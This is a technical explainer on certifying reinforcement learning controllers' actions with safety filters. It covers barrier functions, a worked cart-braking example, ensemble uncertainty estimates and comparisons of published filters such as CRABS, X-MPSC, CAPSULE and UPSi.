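# Certifying the actions of reinforcement learning controllers with neural network ensembles and barrier constraints

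## What it means to certify an action

A reinforcement learning controller is a computer program that learns to operate a machine by trial and error. While it learns, and sometimes long afterwards, it may propose an action that would drive a robot into a wall or overload a motor. Certifying an action means checking, before the machine carries it out, that the machine will still be able to stay within its limits afterwards. A separate component between the controller and the machine, called a safety filter, does this check. It passes the action if it can certify it, and otherwise changes it as little as possible.

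Certifying an action here means doing a new calculation at every time step, perhaps ten or a hundred times a second. This differs from certifying an aircraft or a medical device, where a regulator judges the whole product from documents and tests. Many machines approved in that way have no safety filter, and having a filter doesn't imply approval.

To check an action, the filter has to predict its effect. Textbook equations are enough for simple machines. For many others, engineers train a model on recorded data. Much of the recent work uses ensembles, which are groups of neural networks that together predict the next state and estimate the uncertainty of that prediction.

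### The closed loop

The state of a system is a list of numbers that describes it at one moment, such as its position and speed. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, write one step of its motion as

next state = f(state, action, disturbance),

where the disturbance covers whatever the controller does not choose, such as a gust of wind. The function f is the system's dynamics, and a dynamics model is an approximation of f that a computer can evaluate. The controller, which the reinforcement learning literature calls a policy, is a rule that turns a state into an action.

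At each step, sensors measure the state and the controller proposes an action. The filter uses the dynamics model to predict where that action leads, then sends either the action or a replacement to the motors. The system moves, and the cycle repeats from the new state. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, compare the filter to a driver assistance system that can overrule a student driver. The filter needs only the state and the proposed action, so it works with any learning algorithm, or with a human at the controls. To the controller, the filter and the machine together behave like a single machine without constraints.

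In reinforcement learning, the system also returns a reward at each step, a number that measures how well the task is going. The learning algorithm adjusts the policy to maximize the expected sum of rewards, usually giving later rewards less weight. To find out which actions earn high rewards, it has to try actions whose results it cannot yet predict, which makes learning dangerous. A constraint is a condition that states and actions must meet regardless of the reward, such as a limit on torque or a minimum distance from an obstacle.

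Model predictive control is an older technique that handles constraints directly. A computer uses the dynamics model to plan a sequence of actions over a finite horizon, choosing the sequence that minimizes an objective function while satisfying the constraints. It carries out only the first action, then measures the new state and plans again. This could in principle control the system without reinforcement learning. Wabersich, Hewing and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic model predictive safety certification for learning-based control*, explain why one might still want both. Checking whether a car can brake to a low speed takes only a short plan at maximum deceleration, but driving it comfortably and with foresight takes a much longer plan or a different kind of controller. A short-horizon planner can therefore handle safety and leave performance to a learned controller.

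### Budgets for violations and checks on every action

The standard way to describe a task in reinforcement learning is as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving between states. Safety is usually added by using a constrained Markov decision process, in which the designer assigns a cost to each unwanted event. The algorithm then maximises expected reward while keeping the expected total cost under a set limit.

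The constraint applies only to the expected cost. If a crash costs 1, everything else costs 0, and the budget is 0.01, a policy that crashes in one run out of a hundred meets the constraint exactly. The average is also over starting positions, as *Safe Score Matching* (2026) points out, so a policy can satisfy the budget overall and still break the constraint on individual trajectories. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, object that such formulations permit rare but catastrophic failures, and Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, say they encourage safe behaviour without enforcing it. One possible fix, which *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes,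 is to convert the remaining budget into a cost limit for each action.

Setting the budget to zero gives the strict requirement as a limiting case, as Oh and colleagues note. However, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Learning Barrier Certificates*, point out that many algorithms of this family learn what is unsafe only from the costs they observe, after a violation has happened. Such an algorithm cannot complete training without violations. On a simple simulated task, an inverted pendulum, the methods that Luo and Ma compared needed at least 80 unsafe trajectories. These do no harm in a simulator, but a single expensive robot could probably tolerate only one, and for some failures none.

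A budget that limits average violations is sensible where a violation means only a little extra wear. Schoellig and colleagues remark that strict constraint satisfaction may be impossible or far too cautious when disturbances are large. If the noise is unbounded, no filter can guarantee that the constraints will always hold, so the guarantee has to be probabilistic. Wabersich and colleagues require the state to satisfy its constraints with at least a chosen probability at each time step, while Wabersich and Zeilinger require a chosen probability that the constraints hold throughout the run. If violations at different steps were independent, a 99% probability at each step would leave only about a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a violation.

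Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use the exit probability, the chance that the system leaves the safe set within a stated number of steps. In principle, a budget can express the same requirement. If a run of that length has a cost of 1 when it contains a violation and 0 otherwise, the expected cost equals the exit probability. The practical difference is that a budget shapes the policy that training eventually produces, whereas a filter applies to each action from the first training step, however bad the policy still is.

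### A cart and a wall

Certifying an action requires checking more than whether the constraint will hold at the next step, because an action can satisfy the constraint then and still make a later violation unavoidable. Suppose a cart is at distance d from a wall and rolling towards it at speed v. Its brakes can slow it by at most 2 m/s², and the controller picks a new action every 0.1 seconds. The constraint is that d must not fall below zero.

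If the cart is at d = 0.8 m with v = 2 m/s, it can no longer avoid hitting the wall. Full braking at 2 m/s² takes one second to stop it, at an average speed of 1 m/s, so it needs 1 m. It therefore hits the wall after about 0.55 seconds, at about 0.9 m/s. But no action can make it crash within the next 0.1 seconds, so a filter that checked only whether the next state satisfies the constraint would pass any action here.

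Luo and Ma call a state safe if it currently satisfies the stated constraints, and the safe set contains all such states. A state is viable if some choice of actions from then on keeps the system safe forever. A safe state that is not viable is irrecoverable, like the cart's state at 0.8 m. A useful filter therefore has to keep the system in viable states, which means acting well before a constraint is violated.

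For the cart, a formula picks out the viable states. From speed v, full braking takes v/2 seconds at an average speed of v/2, so the stopping distance is v²/4. Define

h = d − v²/4.

The value h is the gap that would remain between the cart and the wall if the cart braked as hard as it could from now on. If h is zero or more, the cart can stop in time. If h is negative, the cart has passed the wall or can no longer avoid it. At d = 0.8 m and v = 2 m/s, h is −0.2 m.

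Suppose now that during one time step the cart brakes at a constant rate b, with b negative when the motor speeds the cart up. Elementary mechanics gives the new distance and speed:

d′ = d − 0.1v + 0.005b

v′ = v − 0.1b

Substituting these into the definition of h and collecting terms gives

h′ = h − (1 − b/2) × (distance travelled during the step).

Under full braking, b is 2, so the bracketed term is zero and h does not change. This also holds if the cart stops partway through the step and the brakes hold it there. Under any weaker braking, h shrinks.

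If the filter passes only actions for which h′ ≥ 0, the cart never crashes. The proof is by induction. We assume that h ≥ 0 at the start. If h ≥ 0 at some step, at least one action, full braking, keeps it so, and the filter blocks any action that would make h negative. So h ≥ 0 at the next step too, and therefore at every step. Every state beyond the wall has negative h, so the cart is never beyond the wall at the end of a step. It also cannot cross the wall between checks, because it only rolls forward and is therefore closest to the wall at the end of each step.

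Control theorists call a set forward invariant if every trajectory that starts inside it stays inside. With the filter running, the states with h ≥ 0 form such a set. A barrier function is a function like h that is negative in every unsafe state and whose non-negative region the system should never leave. It is useful because checking each action over the next tenth of a second is enough to keep the system safe indefinitely.

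For example, when the cart is at d = 1.2 m with v = 2 m/s, h is 0.2 m. If the controller proposes accelerating at 2 m/s², the cart would end the step at 0.99 m with a speed of 2.2 m/s, and h would be −0.22 m. The filter substitutes coasting, the nearest action that keeps h from going negative. The cart is then at 1.0 m, still moving at 2 m/s, and h is exactly zero. From then on, the filter allows only full braking until the cart stops. A filter that checked only the next value of d would have let the controller coast until the cart was 0.2 m from the wall, much too close to stop in time.

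The same method works for other machines. In *Control Barrier Functions*, Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) start from an evasive manoeuvre, such as braking or swerving, and set h to the smallest safety margin along the path the system would follow under that manoeuvre. For the cart, the manoeuvre is full braking and the margin is d. A gentler manoeuvre still gives a valid barrier function, but a stricter one. If the designer assumed braking at 1 m/s², h would become d − v²/2, and the filter would require 2 m of room at 2 m/s, where 1 m is enough.

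Oh and colleagues call a filter perfect, or least restrictive, if it replaces every action that would take the system out of the viable states and leaves all other actions alone. The cart's filter is perfect because h marks the viable states exactly. For most machines, the designer knows only some of the viable states, so the filter also blocks some harmless actions.

Wabersich and colleagues define an action as certified safe if the filter returns it unchanged and if continuing to use the filter keeps the system within its constraints from then on. The certificate covers one action in one state, and it holds only while the filter stays on. It doesn't cover the policy that proposed the action, which might well propose a disastrous one at the next step.

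### From known equations to learned models

Ames and colleagues trace the mathematics to the 1940s, when Nagumo worked out when a system that starts in a given set will stay there. The motion must not point outwards on the boundary of the set. In 2004 Prajna and Jadbabaie, in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, applied the idea to systems that mix continuous motion with sudden switches, such as a physical plant under digital control. Their barrier certificate has the opposite sign to the cart's h. It is positive in the unsafe region and zero or negative where the system starts, and wherever it equals zero the motion must not increase it. These conditions prove that no trajectory can cross from the starting region to the unsafe one, without the need to compute all the states the system might reach. A later paper, *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety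 Verification Using Barrier Certificates*, added random disturbances and computed an upper bound on the probability of reaching the unsafe region.

An engineer carried out these proofs once, on a finished design, from known equations. Control barrier functions, which Ames and colleagues survey, apply the condition while the controller runs. At each moment, the controller solves a small optimisation problem to find the action closest to the desired one that still satisfies the barrier condition, so it already acts as a safety filter. But the engineer must still find the barrier function h, and computing the largest region in which a system can stay safe becomes infeasible as the number of state variables grows.

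Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control*, avoided computing the region. Their scheme tests a proposed action by searching for a backup plan, a short sequence of further actions that would bring the system into a small region already known to be safe. The action may go ahead if such a plan exists; otherwise, the system can follow the plan it found earlier. Their first version assumed linear dynamics with bounded disturbances. In the work with the student driver, they extended it to nonlinear systems with a model estimated from data and tried it on a simulated pendulum. In the 2019 version, with Hewing and Carron, they allowed for unbounded noise and had a simulated car learn to follow a track.

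Later methods relied more on learned models. Luo and Ma trained the dynamics model, the barrier function and the policy together, starting only from a safe policy that earned almost no reward. Kaypak and colleagues also learn the dynamics, with an ensemble, and the barrier function. Early data-driven planning filters mostly used Gaussian processes, a statistical method that gives careful error estimates but copes badly with large data sets. According to Frauenknecht and colleagues, Gronauer and colleagues replaced these with ensembles in 2024 but did not guard against actions that look safe only because the model is wrong about them, and the resulting filter failed often. The filter by Frauenknecht and colleagues also requires plans to stay where the ensemble's members largely agree.

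In the cart example, a small model error is enough to make the filter certify an unsafe action. Suppose worn brakes deliver 1.8 m/s² but the model still assumes 2 m/s². From 2 m/s, the cart now needs about 1.11 m to stop. The filter would still compute h = 0 at a distance of 1 m, so it would certify coasting into a state from which a crash is unavoidable.

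## Ensembles that predict the next state and their own uncertainty

The filter on the cart with worn brakes failed because its model predicted a single next state without estimating how wrong that prediction might be. A safety filter works better with a model that predicts a range of next states, with a wider range where its predictions are less accurate.

Two kinds of uncertainty widen the range. Noise (aleatoric) uncertainty is randomness in the machine itself, such as wheels slipping on dust, and recording more data doesn't remove it. Model (epistemic) uncertainty is error from having too little data. A filter can leave room for noise of a known size, but where the model had hardly any data to learn from, nobody knows how much room to leave, so the filter should avoid the action.

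### What one network learns

A probabilistic neural network takes the current state and a proposed action, and outputs a mean m and a variance v for each variable of the next state. Together they define a Gaussian (a bell curve), with about 95% of outcomes within two standard deviations of the mean. The covariance matrix is diagonal, so the network treats errors in different variables, such as position and speed, as unrelated. For a drone with 12 state variables, the network then outputs 24 numbers instead of the 90 needed with a full covariance matrix. However, it can't represent how errors in different variables are related, and a gust that pushes the drone off course usually changes its speed as well.

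To train the network, engineers record transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state x that followed. The training algorithm then adjusts the network's weights to make the recorded next states as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing the negative logarithm of their probability. Gronauer, Haider and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification*, give the loss in a compact form. For one variable of one transition, it is

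loss = (x − m)²/v + log v.

The first term is the squared error divided by the predicted variance, so a large error adds little to the loss if the network also predicted a large variance. Minimizing this term alone would push the variance towards infinity. The second term prevents that because it increases with v.

Suppose the squared error averages 0.04 for some kind of transition. A predicted variance v of 0.04 gives an average loss of 1 + log 0.04, or about −2.2. A variance of 0.16 gives −1.6, and a variance of 0.01 gives −0.6. In general, the loss is smallest when v equals the mean squared error, and a variance four times too small raises the loss more than one four times too large.

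*CAPSULE* (Narava, Verma and colleagues, 2026) gives a version of the formula that halves the first term but not the second, so the variance that minimizes it is half the mean squared error. If the code follows the printed formula, the predicted standard deviations are about 29% too small, and so are the safety margins that depend on them.

Even the correct loss only matches the variance v to the errors on the training data. A large network trained on few transitions can fit nearly all of them exactly, and the loss is then lowest when v is close to zero, even though the machine is still noisy. A network that is too simple makes systematic errors, which increase v and get counted as noise.

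### Why several networks disagree

A single network outputs a variance even where it has no training data, but that variance has not been fitted to any recorded outcomes there. The usual remedy is to train several networks on the same system and measure how much their predictions differ. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell described such ensembles of probabilistic networks in 2017. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra, McAllister and Levine, 2018) used them to plan actions, and the later work on safety filters follows its approach.

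The members need some source of variety. In *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024), each network trains on its own sample of the transitions, drawn at random with replacement, which omits about a third of them and repeats others. Luo and Ma train every member on the same data, so their networks differ only in their random initial weights and the order of the training data.

This variety matters only where data is thin. Suppose engineers have recorded the cart braking thousands of times, but always at speeds below 1 m/s. Every member must match those recordings to avoid a large loss, so their predictions are close together in that range. No recordings constrain the predictions at 3 m/s. Many different curves fit the slow data equally well but diverge at higher speeds, and the initial weights largely determine which one a network learns. One member might predict braking at 2 m/s² at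 any speed, and another that the brakes fade to 1.5 m/s². The predicted stopping distances from 3 m/s are then 2.25 m and 3 m. A few recordings at that speed would bring the two predictions together, which is why disagreement can serve as an estimate of model uncertainty.

### What Gaussian processes did better

Unlike ensembles, the Gaussian processes in earlier filters get their uncertainty directly from a formula. A Gaussian process makes a prediction by comparing the new input with every recorded one. The variance starts at a fixed value and falls more when the recorded inputs are more similar to the new one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses a version in which similarity decays exponentially with squared distance. Far from all the data, similarity is practically zero and the variance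 returns to its starting value. The formula therefore guarantees high uncertainty away from the data, which ensembles usually show but do not guarantee.

The drawback of Gaussian processes is that exact computation grows with the cube of the number of transitions. Frauenknecht and colleagues began their simulated experiments with 8,192 transitions for a cart balancing a pole and 65,536 for a drone. With eight times as much data, an exact Gaussian process would need 512 times as much computation for the drone. Goodall and Belardinelli reduce the computation by summarizing the data with a smaller set of representative points, which loses some accuracy. For a neural network, the time for one pass through the data is proportional to the number of transitions, and the time to make a prediction doesn't depend on that number. Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026), in *All Models are Wrong,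 Knowing Where is Useful*, add that complex systems need models that can represent more complicated functions than the early work with Gaussian processes allowed.

The switch to ensembles gave up some theoretical support. Goodall and Belardinelli prove that their filter keeps the system safe with a chosen probability if, among other conditions, the model is calibrated, meaning that its errors are no larger than its stated uncertainty allows. They argue that Gaussian processes typically meet this condition under standard smoothness assumptions, but no such argument is available for ensembles. *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) examined ensembles that estimate future rewards and found no explicit theoretical or empirical evidence that their uncertainty narrows as data accumulates.

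The practical loss is probably smaller than the theoretical one. The filter by Goodall and Belardinelli allowed some violations early in training, before its Gaussian process was well calibrated. A proof that assumes good calibration doesn't apply during that period, which is also when an untrained controller proposes its worst actions.

### Four ways to check an action

Each ensemble member gives the filter a mean and a variance, and the filter must turn these predictions into one decision. Published methods do this differently and can reach opposite decisions from the same predictions. For example, two members might predict that a robot will be 0.9 m and 1.5 m from a wall after its next action, each with a variance of 0.04 m² (a standard deviation of 0.2 m). The robot must stay at least 0.75 m away.

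CRABS, the method by Luo and Ma, uses only the means. It treats them as the set of possible next states and requires the barrier function to be non-negative at each one. The lowest mean is 0.9 m, so the action passes. Ignoring the variances is reasonable in their setting because they assume the real system has no noise. But the set is a coarse approximation, as Luo and Ma acknowledge. The real next state will almost never equal one of the means, and the check works only if that state is no less safe than the least safe mean.

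X-MPSC, the filter by Gronauer and colleagues, computes a separate range of next states for each ensemble member and requires every range to satisfy the constraints. With the range set at one standard deviation either side of the mean, one member's range extends down to 0.7 m, so the filter blocks the action. A single member can therefore block an action, and adding members can only make the check stricter.

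However, X-MPSC doesn't limit how much the members can disagree, and neither does CRABS. If the two means were 2 m and 9 m, both ranges would clear the wall and the action would pass, although at least one member must be badly wrong. An optimizer that searches for actions acceptable to every member may well find such cases, since it needs only a region where the members' errors all happen to make an action look safe. Frauenknecht and colleagues attribute X-MPSC's frequent failures to this weakness, known as model exploitation.

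CAPSULE, the method by Narava and colleagues, averages the members' predicted means and standard deviations separately. In the example, these averages are 1.2 m and 0.2 m. With a 95% margin of 1.96 standard deviations, the robot stays at least 0.81 m from the wall, so the action passes. But if the member that predicts 0.9 m is right, the robot has about a 23% chance of coming too close.

Narava and colleagues say their formulation captures total uncertainty, but their margin contains only the average predicted noise. *Uncertainty-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving* (2021) defines the total variance of an ensemble as the mean of the members' variances plus the variance of their means. For the robot this is 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13, a standard deviation of 0.36 m. The lower end of the same 95% margin would then be 0.49 m, and the filter would block the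 action. Leaving out the variance of the means does little harm where the members agree, and Narava and colleagues train on a million recorded transitions before the controller acts. But a controller that explores can still leave the region those transitions cover and reach states where the members may disagree.

### Fusing the members and measuring certainty

UPSi, the filter by Frauenknecht and colleagues, keeps noise and disagreement apart and tests each one. It takes its formulas from Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2025), in *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, who borrowed them from sensor fusion, the practice of combining several imperfect measurements of the same thing. Each member plays the part of a sensor that measures the next state. If member i predicts mean mᵢ and variance vᵢ for a state variable, the filter computes

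noise variance v̄ = 1 / average of (1/vᵢ)

fused mean m̄ = v̄ × average of (mᵢ/vᵢ)

disagreement variance d = average of (mᵢ − m̄)²

gain G = v̄ / (v̄ + d).

Members with a smaller predicted variance get more weight in the fused mean. The gain G is the share of the total variance that comes from noise. It is 1 when all the members predict the same mean, and approaches 0 as their disagreement becomes much larger than the noise.

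The formula for v̄ accounts for the members not being independent. If five sensors with unrelated errors each had a variance of 0.04, combining their readings would cut the variance to 0.008. But five networks trained on much the same data tend to make similar mistakes, and the noise they estimate comes from the machine, so it doesn't shrink when more networks estimate it. The formula averages the inverse variances, so v̄ stays at 0.04. If no member underestimates the noise, v̄ doesn't either.

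A single overconfident member can dominate the fused prediction. If one member's variance is 0.04 and the other's is 0.0001, v̄ is about 0.0002, and the fused mean is almost exactly the overconfident member's prediction. The fusion therefore depends heavily on the assumption that no member underestimates the noise. Frauenknecht and colleagues say that engineers can enforce this assumption through the networks' initial variances.

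If two members each predict a variance of 0.04 and their means are 1.0 and 1.2, the fused mean is 1.1. Each member's mean is 0.1 away from it, so d = 0.01 and G = 0.04/0.05 = 0.8. For the robot near the wall, the means are 0.9 and 1.5, so the fused mean is 1.2 and each member's mean is 0.3 away. This gives d = 0.09 and G = 0.04/0.13 ≈ 0.31.

The certain set contains the state-action pairs for which G, averaged over the state variables, is at least some threshold. Frauenknecht and colleagues used thresholds of 0.9 for a pendulum, 0.7 for the cart with a pole and 0.9 for the drone, which they found by trying different settings. A threshold of 0.9 allows a typical disagreement of up to a third of the noise's standard deviation, and 0.7 allows about two thirds. A pair with G = 0.8 would therefore be in the certain set for the cart but not for the drone, and the robot's 0.31 is below all three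 thresholds.

| Method | What it compares with the 0.75 m limit | Lowest distance | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRABS | Each member's mean | 0.90 m | Pass |
| X-MPSC | Each member's range, one standard deviation wide on each side | 0.70 m | Block |
| CAPSULE | Averaged mean minus a 95% noise margin | 0.81 m | Pass |
| UPSi | Fused mean minus a 95% noise margin, with a separate test of G | 0.81 m | Block, because G ≈ 0.31 |

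UPSi's separate test would also block the robot's action in the example where the ensemble members predict 2 m and 9 m and G is about 0.003. Of the four methods, only UPSi blocks an action purely because the members disagree.

Averaging G over the drone's 12 state variables weakens the test, though. If G were 1 for eleven variables and 0 for the last, the average would be 0.92, and the pair would still count as certain at a threshold of 0.9. The last variable might be the roll angle, one of the two quantities the drone has to keep within limits. The method in the 2025 paper by Frauenknecht and colleagues avoids this by giving each variable its own threshold and stopping prediction as soon as any variable exceeds it. A filter could likewise require the smallest value of G, rather than the average, to clear the threshold.

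There are other ways to summarize an ensemble's uncertainty in a single number. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell average the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between each member's prediction and the mixture of all the members' predictions. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* compares the members in pairs instead, which allows the result to be computed with an exact formula. *Optimistic Model Rollouts for Pessimistic Offline Policy Optimization* (2024) lists further options, including the largest variance that any member predicts, and cites a 2022 comparison in which no measure was best in every environment.

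### When the machine has almost no noise

Because G compares disagreement with noise, even a small disagreement makes G low when there is hardly any noise. Suppose a precise robot arm's position after each step varies by only 0.1 mm, and the members typically differ from their fused mean by 1 mm. In square millimetres, v̄ is 0.01 and d is 1, so G is about 0.01. The filter would treat this prediction as worthless, even though an error of 1 mm hardly matters if the nearest obstacle is half a metre away. As the noise approaches zero, G approaches zero for any nonzero disagreement, and the certain set becomes almost empty.

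Heavy noise has the opposite effect. If the position varies by 50 cm and the members differ from the fused mean by 25 cm, G is 0.8, which passes a threshold of 0.7. The filter then accepts a model error 250 times larger than the one it rejected on the precise arm, although the wide margin it leaves for the noise may cover some of the error. The Kullback–Leibler divergence has the same defect because it also measures disagreement relative to the predicted noise.

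A simple fix is to set a lower limit on the variance that the networks may predict. Suppose an engineer decides that errors well below 1 cm don't matter, and sets the smallest standard deviation to 1 cm. On the precise arm, G then rises from 0.01 to 0.99. With a threshold of 0.9, the filter accepts disagreement of up to about 3.3 mm, however little noise the machine has. Because this limit is a distance, the engineer can compare it with the distance to the nearest obstacle. Luo and Ma, who assume a system without noise, also measure uncertainty in the units of the state, as the largest distance between any two members' means. They use it to plot the model's progress, not to block actions.

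The 2025 paper computes an uncertainty score for every recorded transition and sets its threshold at the 99th percentile, so about 99% of the recorded transitions count as certain for each state variable. With this threshold, a machine with little noise would no longer lose nearly all of its certain set. But the score comes from the variance (1 − G) × v̄, which can never exceed v̄. On the precise arm, it rises by only about 1% when the disagreement grows from 1 mm to 1 m. Slight variation in the predicted noise between states could easily hide such a small rise. For a machine with almost no noise, a limit in physical units seems safer.

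### When agreement is misleading

All of these methods rely on the members disagreeing where the model is wrong, and there is some evidence that they do. In their 2026 overview, Frauenknecht and colleagues compare maps of an ensemble's true error and its disagreement. Both are low near the training data and high away from it. In the 2025 paper, the fused predictions for a simple random process spread slightly more than the real outcomes, as they should if the networks don't underestimate the noise, and showed no substantial bias. Predictions for a simulated one-legged hopping robot behaved similarly.

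These results support the method under favourable conditions. The main one, stated in the overview, is that the networks have enough capacity to represent the real dynamics. The calculation behind UPSi also assumes that the fused mean has negligible bias inside the certain set. Disagreement between the members can't confirm this, because an error they all share cancels out. If the means of 1.0 and 1.2 both rise by 0.5, the fused mean moves from 1.1 to 1.6, but d stays at 0.01 and G at 0.8, so the filter can't distinguish the two cases.

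The worn brakes cause an error of this kind. If engineers recorded all the data while the brakes were new, every member predicts braking at 2 m/s². The members agree almost perfectly, G is close to 1, and the filter produces the same error as it did with a single model. The same can happen when the networks lack an input that affects the motion, such as the weight of the load. Adding more networks wouldn't help in either case. Comparing the predictions with new measurements, which the cart produces every time it brakes, would expose the error.

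A network that is too simple is harder to detect. All the members make roughly the same systematic error, and the training loss adds that error to the predicted noise. This keeps d small and makes v̄ too large. Both effects raise G, so the filter's confidence rises as the model gets worse. The larger v̄ also widens the safety margin, but that margin is sized for random errors that partly cancel. A systematic error pushes in the same direction at every step, so over a long plan the real state can still drift outside the predicted range.

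Uncertainty estimates can also be unreliable for inputs far from the data. *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* warns that networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive values on and replace negative ones with zero, can give arbitrary uncertainty estimates for extreme inputs. The networks in the UPSi experiments use tanh units instead, whose output levels off for large inputs. Far enough from the data, each member's prediction stops changing, so the disagreement stays at whatever level it has reached. The predicted noise is just as unreliable there. If it were 1.0 for the robot near the wall, where d is 0.09, G would be 0.92 and the pair would count as certain. The enormous noise margin would probably block the action anyway, but a filter shouldn't have to depend on that.

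More data doesn't always help either. In their 2025 paper, Frauenknecht and colleagues found that, on a simulated four-legged robot, the predictions that stayed within their method's uncertainty limits became shorter as training went on. They attribute this to networks that overfit the first data they received and then generalized poorly to later data. UPSi's theory, however, assumes that the certain set never shrinks as data accumulates.

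Luo and Ma tested their method on systems with two to four state variables. With more variables, they found it difficult to train a model that was accurate and calibrated even on the kind of data it had learned from. Models that work from camera images first compress each image into a short list of numbers and then predict how that list changes. According to the 2026 overview, uncertainty in these models has hardly been studied, and they behave fundamentally differently from models that predict a robot's joint angles and speeds. The overview cites *Biased Dreams* (Berger and colleagues, 2026) on the limits of estimating uncertainty in image-based models. The evidence in favour of ensemble disagreement therefore comes mostly from simulated machines whose state the filter can read directly.

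## Checking one step ahead with a given barrier function

Besides the ensemble's prediction, the filter needs a barrier function to decide on an action. Suppose an engineer has already supplied one, like the formula h = d − v²/4 for the cart. The simplest filter then looks only one step ahead and solves a small optimization problem at each step:

minimize (action − proposed action)²

subject to h(predicted next state) ≥ κ·h(current state).

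The second line is the barrier condition, with κ between 0 and 1. If a machine has several motors, its action consists of several numbers, and the filter minimizes the sum of the squared changes to them.

The cart's filter in the first section used κ = 0, so h could drop to zero in a single step. With κ = 0.5, h can lose at most half its value per step, so the cart has to start slowing down earlier.

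Suppose the cart is 1.5 m from the wall and moving at 2 m/s, so h is 0.5 and the next h must be at least 0.25. Let u be the cart's acceleration towards the wall during the next 0.1 seconds, with negative values for braking. The cart ends the step at a distance of 1.3 − 0.005u and a speed of 2 + 0.1u, which gives

next h = 0.3 − 0.105u − 0.0025u².

If the controller proposes u = 1, the next h would be about 0.19, which is too low. The largest acceleration that satisfies the condition is about 0.47 m/s², so the filter sends that value to the motor. If the engineer wants a margin of 0.05 for errors in the model, the predicted h has to be at least 0.30, and the filter cuts the acceleration to zero.

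A positive κ already leaves some room for error. In this state, the model could overestimate the next h by 0.25 and the real value would still not be negative. But this room shrinks with h and is only 0.01 at h = 0.02, so a filter that works close to the boundary needs a separate margin.

For machines with random disturbances, κ can also control the exit probability. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) did this in *SHIELD* for a walking humanoid robot, the Unitree G1. Their filter requires the expected value of the next h to be at least κ times the current h. They calculate the required κ from a chosen exit probability, a number of steps and bounds on how much h can vary. A lower exit probability requires a higher κ and therefore more cautious walking.

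### When the problem is a quadratic program

A quadratic program is an optimization problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints. A computer can solve a small one within each time step. The filter's objective is already quadratic, so its optimization problem is a quadratic program if the barrier condition is linear in the action.

It is linear if the model and the barrier both have a suitable form. The model must be control-affine, meaning that

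next state = f(state) + g(state) × action,

where f and g can be as complicated as the designer likes. The barrier must be a weighted sum of the state variables plus a constant. Then the next h is also a constant plus a multiple of the action.

The cart's model is control-affine, but its barrier contains v², so the condition contains u². Agrawal and Sreenath (2017), in *Discrete Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Control of Discrete Systems*, showed that a filter with discrete time steps generally must solve a nonlinear program. Under certain conditions, including the cart's, this becomes a program with quadratic constraints. The cart's program is still easy to solve because the permitted accelerations form a single interval.

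Other barriers can make the smallest correction harder to find. If a robot must stay outside a circle around a pillar, the permitted actions may split into two separate groups, one for passing on each side. A solver that starts in the wrong group may never find the smallest correction. Linear barriers avoid this problem, but they can describe only regions with flat sides. *Tractable Compositions of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2020) proposes nonlinear barriers designed so that the condition remains linear in the action.

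*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Emam, Notomista and colleagues, 2021) avoids the restriction by working in continuous time. The rate at which h changes is its slope multiplied by the rate at which the state changes, so with control-affine dynamics it is linear in the action even if h is curved. For the cart at 2 m/s, h changes at a rate of −2 − u. If h may lose half its value per 0.1 seconds, the rate must be at least −2.5, so u can be at most 0.5. This is close to the exact limit of 0.47, but holding u = 0.5 for the whole step would bring h down to about 0.247, just below the required 0.25. The approximation improves as the steps get shorter, so Emam and colleagues require the filter to run at a sufficiently high frequency.

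### When no action qualifies

With κ = 0.5 and no margin, the cart's filter always has a solution while h ≥ 0, because full braking leaves h unchanged. With the margin of 0.05, full braking satisfies the condition only if h − 0.05 ≥ 0.5h, so h must be at least 0.1. When 0 ≤ h < 0.1, no action satisfies the condition, although full braking would still stop the cart in time if the model is right.

A solver that reports failure at that moment leaves the machine without a command. Designers therefore add a slack variable ε, a number that the solver can use to relax the condition:

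h(predicted next state) ≥ κ·h(current state) − ε, with ε ≥ 0.

The objective heavily penalizes the slack ε, which keeps it as small as possible. At h = 0.06, the cart's filter applies full braking and uses a slack of 0.02.

If the slack never exceeds some value ε, the system may leave the region where h ≥ 0, but it stays where h ≥ −ε/(1 − κ). This follows from adding ε/(1 − κ) to both sides of the relaxed condition, which turns it into an ordinary barrier condition for h + ε/(1 − κ). *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks* (Cheng, Orosz and colleagues, 2019) proves this result and describes the effect as graceful degradation.

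The cart doesn't get this protection, because the limit on the slack has to hold throughout the enlarged region. The cart needs a slack of 0.05 at h = 0, which would keep h above −0.1, but at h = −0.1 it needs 0.1. If model errors reduced h by 0.05 m at every step, h would keep falling even under full braking. Even if h stayed above −0.1, a negative h means that the cart is going to hit the wall.

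A more cautious barrier can help, such as h = d − v²/2, which assumes braking at only 1 m/s². Full braking from 2 m/s then raises h by 0.19 in one step, which easily covers the margin. Below 0.6 m/s it raises h by less than 0.05, so the margin would have to shrink as the cart slows down.

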